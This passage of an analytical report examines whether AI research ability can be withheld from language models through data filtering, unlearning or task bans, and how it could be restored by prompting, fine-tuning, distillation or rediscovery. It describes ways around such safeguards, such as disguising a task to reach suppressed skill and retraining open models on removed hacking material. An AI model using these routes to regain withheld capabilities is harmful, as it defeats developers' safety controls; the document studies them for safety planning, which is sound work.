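The forget and retain sets would share much of their content. Most lines of a training script read files, loop over data or write results to a log. RMU's forget term would push the activations for these lines towards random values, while its retain term would hold them in place for similar lines in other programs. The model could satisfy both terms only by detecting from context whether a program trains a neural network, and scrambling its activations if so. The programming skill would remain intact, and a user might be able to access it by disguising the task. No experiment has shown this for machine learning,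 but it would fit with how quickly fine-tuning reverses RMU.

A developer could reduce the conflict by putting only the distinctive tokens in the forget set, such as the lines that define the network or set the learning rate. *DETER* tested suppressing only medical tokens instead of whole documents. This did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but the model relearned medicine more easily.

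### Whether a module could hold research skill

The Lisp experiment suggests that a module can hold at least some knowledge of programming. However, Lisp is unusually easy to separate, because its files are easy to identify and its syntax, full of nested parentheses, looks very different from that of most other languages. A model without its Lisp module has still learned about loops, recursion and testing from other languages, so it probably loses mostly the knowledge specific to Lisp.

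A machine learning module would probably hold details specific to the field, such as the names of PyTorch functions, typical learning rates, common tricks and the findings of particular papers. During training, a module learns only what helps to reduce the errors that the general weights leave. If the general weights can already predict how a careful programmer finds a bug, the module will learn little of that skill, and deleting the module won't remove the skill. Freezing the general weights while training on machine learning text doesn't solve this, because they learn the same skill from other text.

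The GRAM researchers also looked at which words a model predicts worse after they delete a module. In their examples, predictions got worse mainly for specialist terms such as "viral" and "fission", and hardly changed for everyday words. A developer would want this when removing facts, but many research decisions, such as stopping a run early or repeating a surprising result, involve no specialist terms. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM, filtering or any other method to separate them cleanly.

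A better test would be to replace Lisp with Python code that trains neural networks, keep all other Python in the general data, and see whether deleting the module made the model worse at predicting training scripts but not other programs.

Even if the module held research skill, GRAM would do little to slow research inside the company, because staff could use the full model by leaving the module on. Unlearning has the same drawback, since the original model exists before the removal begins.

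## Whether research ability can be separated from general coding and reasoning

Filtering, task bans and unlearning can work only if AI research ability is at least partly separate from the ability to program and reason. Their value depends on how much research ability a model would have if its developer trained it on everything except machine learning, and how much general ability it would lose. If machine learning text mostly repeats lessons that a model also gets from other code and science, leaving it out would barely reduce the model's research ability or its general ability.

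### From general coding to machine learning

The best available evidence on the first question comes from *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which added general training and machine learning training in separate stages. *MLExpert* started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, and tested it after each stage on the 22 Kaggle competitions of MLE-Bench Lite.

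| Training so far | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% |
| Plus imitation of general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| Plus imitation of machine learning and scientific experiments | 62.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks | 72.7% |

General training accounted for 9.1 of the 34.8 points gained, about a quarter. The percentages correspond to 25, 31, 41 and 48 medals in 66 attempts, so the general stage added only six medals, some of which could be luck. The two later stages added 17, which is hard to attribute to chance. They needed surprisingly little material, since the imitation stage used 636 recorded runs, about a third of them from scientific tasks.

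The original Qwen model had almost certainly trained on many machine learning papers and training scripts, so the 37.9% is the score of a model that already knew the field. The experiment therefore shows what practice adds to such a model, but not how well the model would have done without that knowledge.

Results from one competition, on recognizing birds from sound recordings, suggest that practice and knowledge work together. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The model trained only by imitation improved from 0.60 to 0.88, while the final model improved from 0.58 to 0.964. The final model began with simple sound features and decision trees, moved to a network that other researchers had trained on audio, then fine-tuned a newer one and averaged several saved versions. This progress required persistence, but it also required knowledge that such networks existed.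 A model whose training data had been filtered to remove that knowledge might be just as persistent and never try one.

Two studies of programming suggest different answers. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) reports that extra pretraining on the written material around code, such as bug reports and developers' discussions, gave models only a small advantage in understanding it, especially the most recent models. It suggests that good general training may be enough. But those models had probably read many bug reports already, and additional exposure may matter much less than the first. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns in its title against assuming that skill transfers even within programming. Its experiments include fine-tuning models separately on writing, completing and repairing code to measure how much each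 kind of training helps with the others.

### What correlations between benchmarks can't show

Comparisons of many models across many tests also show that models good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

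Researchers often summarize such patterns with a common factor, a single number for each model that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this factor accounts for about half the variance. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a weight of 0.26 in it, similar to the weights of science, mathematics and programming tests. Other analyses find that the common factor accounts for more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts its share at 75% among 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% and also finds up to two smaller factors.

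It is tempting to conclude that research ability is just general ability under another name, and that nobody could remove one without the other. But this doesn't follow, because the developers of these models trained them on everything at once. Suppose that research ability *R* depends on general ability *G* and on training specific to machine learning, *M*:

R = aG + bM

A company with more computing power and better data usually improves both, so across ordinary models *M* is roughly proportional to *G*. If M = kG, then

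R = (a + bk)G

and research ability will correlate perfectly with general ability, whatever *a* and *b* are. Withholding sets *M* to zero and leaves R = aG, so the share of research ability that survives is a / (a + bk). If a + bk = 1, the survivors could keep 90% of their research ability (a = 0.9) or 10% (a = 0.1), and the benchmark scores of ordinary models would look exactly the same in both cases. Only a model with an unusually low *M* for its *G* can tell them apart.

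Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity in terms of two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately, and the abilities rise together because customers want all of them. Withholding would be much more promising in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component of the scores, which is higher for models that are good at using computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. However, the component was only borderline significant.

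Release dates also inflate the correlations. If a comparison includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, almost any test will rank them the same way. Zhu (2026) tried to correct for this in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores from July 2026. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered that share to 59.6%, but with only 96 complete sets of scores, the margin of error on the drop included zero.

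Zhu also predicted each benchmark from the others. For tests of economically useful work, a single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. That improvement disappeared with another family of prediction methods, so the evidence for separate abilities is modest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds that, in a smaller set of models, one component explains 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, yet scores on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, are almost uncorrelated. The dominance of a single factor therefore depends a good deal on the choice of tests and models.

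### An expert who has never met machine learning

A thought experiment may help show which research abilities a model would likely keep if machine learning research data and training tasks were withheld. In it, an expert programmer and mathematician who has never come across machine learning receives a GPU cluster, a training library with its documentation, and a small language model to improve at mathematics.

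She would do much of the work well at once:

- She could get the cluster running, read the library's source code, prepare the data, write tests and find out why a program is slow.
- She would understand the training procedure, because it applies calculus that she already knows.
- She could work out what fits on the hardware. If the library stores 16 bytes for each weight during training, a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB before any working memory, so it won't fit on a GPU with 80 GB.
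- She could plan a fair comparison. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a point, she needs about 16 runs of each version.

Within a week, she would probably learn what newcomers usually learn from tutorials. She would see the training error shoot up when the learning rate is too high, the model memorize its examples after too many passes, and correct answers sometimes come out in the wrong format. The library would help a lot, since its default settings and example scripts reflect years of other people's trial and error. By the end of the week, she might do quite well on a task like those in PostTrainBench.

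Other knowledge takes much longer to learn because people rarely write it down. An experienced researcher has a sense of which improvements in small models will vanish in large ones, whether a sudden jump in training error will ruin the run, and which published results to distrust. The researcher may also know which of two ideas deserves the next month of computing time. Our expert could calculate that a fair comparison of two methods needs 32 runs, but an experienced researcher might guess which is better after two runs.

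Filtering papers and tutorials out of the training data would mostly remove what a skilled programmer and mathematician new to machine learning learns in the first week. It would leave the model's programming and mathematical ability intact, and it can't remove research experience that was never written down. But the model would still have to rediscover or look up many specific findings, which would probably take much longer than a week.

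The comparison with a human expert is also limited because the expert remembers what she learned days earlier, while a model starting a new session has only its notes, unless someone has trained it on the results.

Small models are much worse than a human expert at learning a field that was missing from their training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on text from before 1931, so it should never have seen a computer program. They then showed it and smaller versions some example Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter forward five places, the model wrote the reverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly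 with size but did far worse than matching ones trained on modern web text.

This shows that a few examples can't replace a whole missing field, at least in models of this size. But the old-text models had not learned programming, while a model trained without machine learning data would still be an expert programmer. It would be more like a coding agent faced with a new programming language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that the leading agents adapt by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. A new language is easier to learn than a new science, though, because the agent can immediately check whether its program works.

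### What a model would lose

The second question, how much general ability depends on machine learning text, has a more direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* compared two models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text with most discussions of AI removed. The filter was meant to remove stories and arguments about misbehaving AI, but its blocklist was broad, and "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were among the terms that most often triggered it. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the mid-training text. Repeated documents from the remaining text filled the gaps, so both models trained on the same number of tokens.

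The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one. Both scored 53% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K, and the average over seven tests fell from 49% to 48% with filtering. The largest drop, from 33% to 28%, was on CUTE, which tests whether a model understands how words are spelled. Spelling has no obvious connection to text about AI, and each model was trained only once, so this drop may be due to chance.

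This is encouraging because the filter removed far more text than a precise machine learning filter would. However, none of the seven tests involved programming, and the filter targeted text discussing AI more than training code. Both models also had the same unfiltered post-training, which included hundreds of thousands of coding examples. The result makes it unlikely that a model needs articles about AI to pass general exams, but it does not show whether learning from machine learning training code helps a model with other programming.

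Code is the best-known example of training on one kind of text improving performance on other tasks, so experiments with it are relevant to whether research ability can be separated from general ability. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0% and 100% code. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code. Compared with training on no code, it was 3.4% better at that share and 18.3% worse with code alone. Programming ability rose steadily with the share of code, from zero without any.

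Later work has made the benefit of code to reasoning look less certain. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled data on existing models and put the best share of code for language tasks at 15% to 25%. Adding code to a fixed total of text also removes prose, so *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance* improves on the usual design by holding constant either the total or the amount of ordinary language. It found that more code helped with compositional tasks, in which a model must combine familiar parts in new ways. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), more code went with better results on some reasoning tests and worse results on others. However, the researchers compared only three shares of code, from 25% to 45%, and warn that small experiments may not predict results in larger models.

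*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* separated plain programs from text that mixes code with explanations, and found that plain code made models better at programming but did little for difficult mathematics. Worked mathematical examples with visible steps helped most. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that adding a large, varied collection of reasoning examples to pretraining improved performance in mathematics by 28.4% and in code by 9%. If explicit reasoning is what helps, a developer could use worked problems from other subjects to replace whatever machine learning papers contribute to general reasoning.

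None of these studies varied the share of machine learning text, which is far smaller than the share of code. In the earlier worked example, it was 0.5% of the corpus. If 25% code improves reasoning by 3.4% and the effect is proportional, 0.5% would improve it by 0.07%, which no ordinary benchmark could detect. The true effect could be larger, because models usually learn the most from the first examples of anything and because data quality matters. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web code in a code-only model's training data with carefully checked synthetic problems, reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 45%. At that rate, 0.5% would improve reasoning by only about 0.45% and programming by a little over 2%. Giving machine learning text extra weight in mid-training could raise these numbers.

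Removing whole sources of text has had similar results. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models, each with a different source left out, including one without arXiv. Specialized sources mainly helped with their own subjects, though code also helped with mathematics. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of educational web pages, did the most damage to code, mathematics and general knowledge. A filter that removes machine learning text would keep most of these pages, so it would probably harm general ability mainly through the pages it removed by mistake.

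Leaving machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning might do more harm to a model's other abilities. The complete training in *MLExpert* also made the model better at other kinds of optimization. Its average score on twelve problems that required it to improve part of an algorithm rose from 0.32 to 0.43. It clearly beat the published result on five of ten tasks from scientific papers, up from none. However, the training included scientific tasks, and several of the twelve problems involve machine learning, so these gains are not clean evidence that training on machine learning tasks improves performance in other fields.

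### Weighing separability

The most persuasive argument for separability is that a filtered model would lack so much knowledge. Machine learning has accumulated thousands of findings over decades, many of them after long series of failed experiments. However talented, a model without them would start far behind companies that build on the latest results. The agents in Owen and Bye's test struggled to replace even one missing technique, and a filtered model would lack nearly all of them. Practice on machine learning tasks also clearly helps even models that already program well. Withholding this knowledge and practice could therefore greatly reduce research ability with little loss elsewhere.

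However, most of the daily work of AI research takes programming, measurement and patience, which developers want to improve for other reasons. In the equation above, withholding does not change *aG*, and *G* keeps growing. A future model with no machine learning training could therefore be a better researcher than a current model with plenty of it. Skills also seem to transfer both ways between specialised and general work. *MLExpert* improved at algorithm design, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking although Moonshot had removed security material. Anthropic has warned that some abilities may be too entangled for any method to separate, and this seems most likely to apply to debugging and experimental judgement.

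The evidence suggests that a developer could withhold knowledge of recent methods more easily than skill in research engineering. Careful filtering would probably leave general ability intact, because that ability doesn't depend much on machine learning text. This is good for customers who use the model for other work, but the filtered model would also keep most of the ability it needs to learn the field.

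### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test needs a model good enough to do research, which rules out models as small as those in *Alignment Pretraining*. A model like the one Du and colleagues started from would be more suitable. That model won medals in 37.9% of attempts before any extra training, so its score had room to rise or fall.

The team would pretrain one model with machine learning text removed, and another with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed. It would then train two versions of each with reinforcement learning, one on machine learning tasks and the other on different tasks, using the same amount of computing power. Comparing the four models would show what the text and the tasks each contribute, and whether either can make up for the other. A further pretraining run could omit only the ordinary text that the filter removes by mistake. If that model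 were also worse at coding, the filter's errors would be the cause.

Before testing research ability, the team would have to check that the filtered models don't know about machine learning. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove modern text, but their model still knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If a filtered model could explain LoRA, a good research score might only mean that the filter had failed. The team should also run the main tests without internet access, and use a separate round to measure how much access helps.

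The team would need to score each model on research, coding unrelated to machine learning, and reasoning. It could then calculate how much of each ability remains by subtracting a floor from both scores, as with the weapons filter.

The floor for research would be the score for doing no real work, such as submitting an untrained model. Suppose the floor were 10%, the model trained with both the text and the tasks scored 60%, and the filtered model scored 40%. The filtered model would then keep 30 of the 50 points above the floor, or 60% of the research ability. The team should decide in advance what values would count as success.

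| Research | Coding and reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls a lot | Hardly change | The abilities are separable at this size |
| Hardly changes | Hardly change | Other training teaches most of what research needs |
| Falls a lot | Fall a lot | The abilities are entangled, or the filter removed too much ordinary text |
| Hardly changes | Fall a lot | The filter removed the wrong material |

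The research tests should include open-ended problems as well as competitions, because a filtered model could be good at tuning a known kind of program but poor at choosing what to study. The team would also need about 390 attempts by each model, or 18 rounds of the 22 competitions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in medal rates near 50%. Having both models attempt the same tasks could reduce this number, and adding new tasks would be more informative than repeating old ones.

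Such an experiment would be expensive for a university but not for a frontier company. Each *Alignment Pretraining* model cost about $35,000 to train. A model that uses 3 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 12 times as much computation, or roughly $400,000 at the same price and efficiency. Models of this design tend to use hardware less efficiently, and reinforcement learning would add to the cost, so three pretraining runs and all the later stages might cost a few million dollars.

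The team should repeat the comparison at two or more model sizes, even if the smaller models can only answer questions and complete short scripts. The effect of filtering might grow with size, as it did for medical text. If it shrank instead, filtering that works on today's models could stop working within a generation or two.

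## How a model can regain what was withheld

A model that lacks machine learning knowledge but can still program and reason is well equipped to learn the field. Someone can give it the missing papers to read, or train it on them or on the output of a model that has learned them. It may also be able to rediscover some of the papers' results by experiment.

### Reading the missing papers

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model's weights can't by itself control what the model does, because of in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to learn a task from a description or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

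In their example, a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The model knows what a cat is, and it knows that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can restore it by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras. In symbols,

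M(X) ≈ M′(context + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model without the knowledge, and X is a question about the missing subject.

The argument also applies to filtering, because it doesn't depend on how the developer removed the knowledge. The best possible unlearning would produce a model just like a perfectly filtered one, which had never trained on the material. Even that model could learn about tigers from one sentence. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study likewise used biology facts from the prompt.

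Some machine learning methods can be described in a sentence or two. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B has 16 columns, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A model that knows linear algebra could probably program this from the description. The formula doesn't include the learning rate or the cases where the method fails, so the model would need more reading or some practice to use it well.

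Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments and acknowledge that a description isn't enough for every task. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from programming. The researchers used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They then gave the models problems that a program can solve within the time limit only by using the suppressed algorithm or one as fast. The table shows how often the models succeeded with different amounts of help.

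| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

A full explanation helped far more than a general hint. A good tutorial with code is like a full explanation, but many research papers leave out details that a reader needs. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, even the stronger agents don't always recover the full result. Those agents already know machine learning, so a filtered model would probably do worse with the same papers.

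A prompt also has limited room. A 300,000-token prompt holds about 30 papers of 10,000 tokens each. Web search helps if the model knows what to look for. When Zhao and colleagues stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing the models' weights, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. A model that has never seen a method's name may also be slow to find the right page, but a human researcher can solve that problem by giving it a short reading list.

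### Training the knowledge back in

Further training puts withheld knowledge back into the weights, and the medical and protein experiments showed that this can take a tiny fraction of the original data. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm tested practical skill by fine-tuning Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model on 100,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. The model had previously managed only one-line programs and small edits. After fine-tuning, it solved 4.5% of 446 real software problems from SWE-bench, or about 20. A matching model trained on modern web text and then on the same recordings solved 5.8%, or about 26.

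The fine-tuning needed little data compared with pretraining. *mini-coder* puts 400,000 similar recordings at about 5.5 billion tokens, so 100,000 would be around 1.4 billion, or 0.5% of the 260 billion tokens used to pretrain the old model.

Remarkably, a model with almost no knowledge of computers nearly caught up with its modern twin, but both scores are very low. ricdomolm's *mini-coder-1.7b* reports 26.8% for a smaller model that started from Qwen3-4B. That model had a modern pretraining corpus, which presumably included a lot of code, but it also trained on four times as many recordings, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The old model may have come close to its twin only because neither had the background to get much further.

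The recordings for mini-coder came from a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scores 33.2% on the same test. Qwen3-4B scored 4.0% before training, so copying the larger model closed 78% of the gap between them. To restore research ability in the same way, a developer would need recordings of an unrestricted model running experiments. *MLExpert* used only 636 recorded runs at its machine learning and science stage, but its starting model already had knowledge of the field.

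Companies that sell access to a strong model can make it harder to copy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying that when its classifiers identify a request to Fable 5 as distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests about frontier model development also go to Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic agreed to make this visible after researchers complained. These controls don't apply to models with public weights. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it on the hacking material that Moonshot left out. A frontier developer can also copy its own older, unfiltered models.

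A filtered model could regain some of the withheld knowledge by accident. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade their model's answers during reinforcement learning, and an earlier version of the model wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. If a developer used an ordinary model to grade a filtered one, the filtered model could pick up research habits from the grader's preferences in the same way.

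### Rediscovery by experiment

Without papers, recordings or further training on machine learning, a model would have to work out the missing ideas itself. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming site rates as easier, and no model recovered any of the 6 it rates as harder. Feedback on failed attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 20.5% to 30.1%, or to 36.6% when a stronger model gave the feedback, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking still recovered only half of the algorithms.

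The researchers treat these rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. This is debatable because the unlearning rewarded answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, so a model may have learned to avoid an idea it could otherwise have found. The large effect of banning names also suggests that some failures come from blocked recall. And a model with 4 billion weights is a poor guide to what a frontier model could invent.

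In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested stronger models on machine learning. They gave teams of six agents the main questions of three recent papers, along with the software and any trained models needed to study them. They withheld the papers' findings and switched off web access. The agents chose their own experiments and shared results. A supervising agent discouraged them from abandoning a line of research too early, and a regular prompt made them reconsider whether their work mattered.

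On average, the teams rediscovered 62.7% of the findings. Other research systems with the same amount of experiment time rediscovered 14% to 21%. Without the supervisor and the regular prompts, the rate on one paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, so good research software can make up for some weaknesses in a model's judgement. Two of the six agents ran on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic substitutes for Fable 5, so the substitute model can contribute to useful research.

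The agents were better at finding patterns than at explaining them. In a task based on a paper about a game-playing network that plans its moves, they found where the network represents future moves but missed that it plans both forwards and backwards. In another task, about how networks remember earlier inputs, they often tried to improve the memory score instead of explaining how the memory worked, and rediscovered only 41.9% of the findings. One of the first paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

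These agents already knew machine learning and were given a well-chosen question, and choosing the question is often a large part of making a discovery. The result therefore shows what might happen if a developer withheld only the latest findings, but not if it withheld the whole field. The models may also have read the planning paper, which dates from 2025, during training. Memory probably explains little of the success, though, because other systems using similar models rediscovered only 6% to 19% of that paper.

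The agents also seem to have found something new in a task on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. The transfer failed when the LoRA matrices were too large, and the agents fixed this by training only the early layers. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this fix. Keeping recent papers from a model that knows the basics may therefore do little to stop it from making progress.

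### Models trained on text from before a cutoff date

Date-limited models come closer to a test of withholding a whole field, because their developers try to leave out everything after a certain year. The developers first have to check that nothing later got in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks this using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how well a model predicts a description of each event and asking it questions about the event. Correct answers about events after the cutoff may indicate a leak. Levine and colleagues found that their model was worse at predicting descriptions of later events, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, but an earlier version had plainly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

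*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model pretrained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer added physics texts and then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, which is weak evidence of rediscovery because whoever chose the observations already knew which ones would matter.

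Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. None of these models, trained only on old text, has come close to such a discovery. But they are tiny by current standards, and their training text contains many scanning errors, so they are weak evidence about what a frontier model could do if only machine learning data were withheld from it.

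### Comparison with biological weapons

Much of the research on filtering concerns biological weapons, where relearning is harder for several reasons.

| | Biological weapons | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Some of the most dangerous details are secret or hard to find | Most methods are public, often with working code |
| Experiments | Need materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Run as software |
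| Feedback | Often takes days or weeks | Takes minutes or hours for small models |
| Scoring | Needs physical measurements | Often automatic |
| Who might restore the ability | Mostly outsiders with limited resources | Possibly the developer, with the weights, the data and a large computing cluster |

Fast feedback is probably the most important difference between machine learning and laboratory research. If a small training run takes ten minutes, one GPU can complete 144 a day and a thousand GPUs can complete 144,000. A laboratory experiment that takes a week gives about 50 results a year. Machine learning experiments can also be scored automatically, so a developer can turn them into reinforcement learning environments and train the model on its own discoveries.

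A model that had read all the public papers could still lack what companies keep secret, such as their best data mixtures and the failures that led to them. That gap would hold back an outsider more than the developer, whose code and experiment logs contain much of the missing information. An agent working on the developer's next model would need access to some of that code and some of those logs.

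Judgement is harder to supply in a document. According to *RECLAIM*, Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide themselves which results to trust. In Du and Chung's study, the agents' proposals received poor ratings, which suggests that this is sensible. But a filtered model's weak judgement might not slow a company much as long as its researchers choose the experiments.

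Computing power limits all AI research. A method that works in a ten-minute run may fail in a model a thousand times larger, and testing it at that size can take weeks on expensive hardware. A filtered model that needed more attempts to find a good method would waste more time on that hardware.

### A delay or a permanent cap

A cap keeps research ability below a fixed level however many new models the developer trains. A delay only means that filtered models reach each level later. If t_u(r) is the date when unfiltered models first reach research ability r, and t_f(r) is the date when filtered models do, the delay is

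D(r) = t_f(r) − t_u(r)

With a cap at level r\*, filtered models would never exceed r\*, so D would be infinite above it. An experiment can show that a certain amount of effort failed to restore an ability, but it can't show that more effort or a better model would also fail.

The British government's AI Security Institute measures a similar delay between open and closed models. According to its report, quoted in Import AI (2026), open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag depends on the task. On 70 narrow hacking tests, the open model GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released 4.3 months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as one released nearly 7 months earlier.

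The same method would work for filtered models. If one came out in August 2026 and scored 17% on PostTrainBench, it would match Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a delay of nine months. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with each generation to see whether the delay was growing or shrinking.

Delay can also mean the tokens or computing power needed to restore the ability. Scaling up the medical result from *DETER* gave a very rough estimate of 1.5 billion tokens for a frontier model. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need

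6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²⁰ calculations

A thousand H100 GPUs, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would finish in about 38 minutes.

Practice would take longer. Cai and colleagues' reinforcement learning ran for 400 steps. If each attempt had 20 turns of 14 seconds, as in Zhou and colleagues' small competitions, running the code would take about 31 hours, even with all the attempts at each step in parallel. The model would also need time to write its programs, and the team to prepare the data and fix problems. A frontier developer that had kept the withheld material could probably still restore much of the missing ability in days or weeks.

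## Effects on safety research and on ordinary machine learning work

A model that is bad at machine learning research will also be bad at much AI safety research, and less useful to the doctors, scientists and companies who train small models for their own work. Withholding research data and training tasks changes the model for everyone who uses it, including the developer's own staff. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic limited access instead, which affected only outside users.

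### Why safety research needs the same skills

To stop a model from lying under pressure, a team might find questions on which it lies, collect honest answers to them, choose a training method, train the model, and check that it has become more honest without getting worse at mathematics. A team that wanted to make the model better at programming would follow the same steps with different examples and a different test.

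Often even the training method is the same. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*, a preferred one *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*, and minimizes

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model learns honesty if the preferred answers are honest and programming if they are working programs, with no other change to the training script.

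Some safety work, such as inventing test scenarios or reading transcripts for signs of deception, needs much less machine learning. But testing a proposed fix usually requires training a model.

### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The work closely resembled a PostTrainBench task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests.

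The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60%, 30% and 15% of the gap on three tests would score (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.15)^(1/3) = 30%. One that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the failure in only one setting. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions, and didn't let agents copy answers from a stronger model.

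Five agents worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably partly lucky. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so agents could be useful even if their average idea were much worse.

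### What a capped model could have done

The agents clearly relied on their machine learning training, since they mostly adapted published methods. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals used preference optimization, usually DPO, and for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A model that had never read about these methods would have had to reinvent them or look them up. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model that lacks machine learning training.

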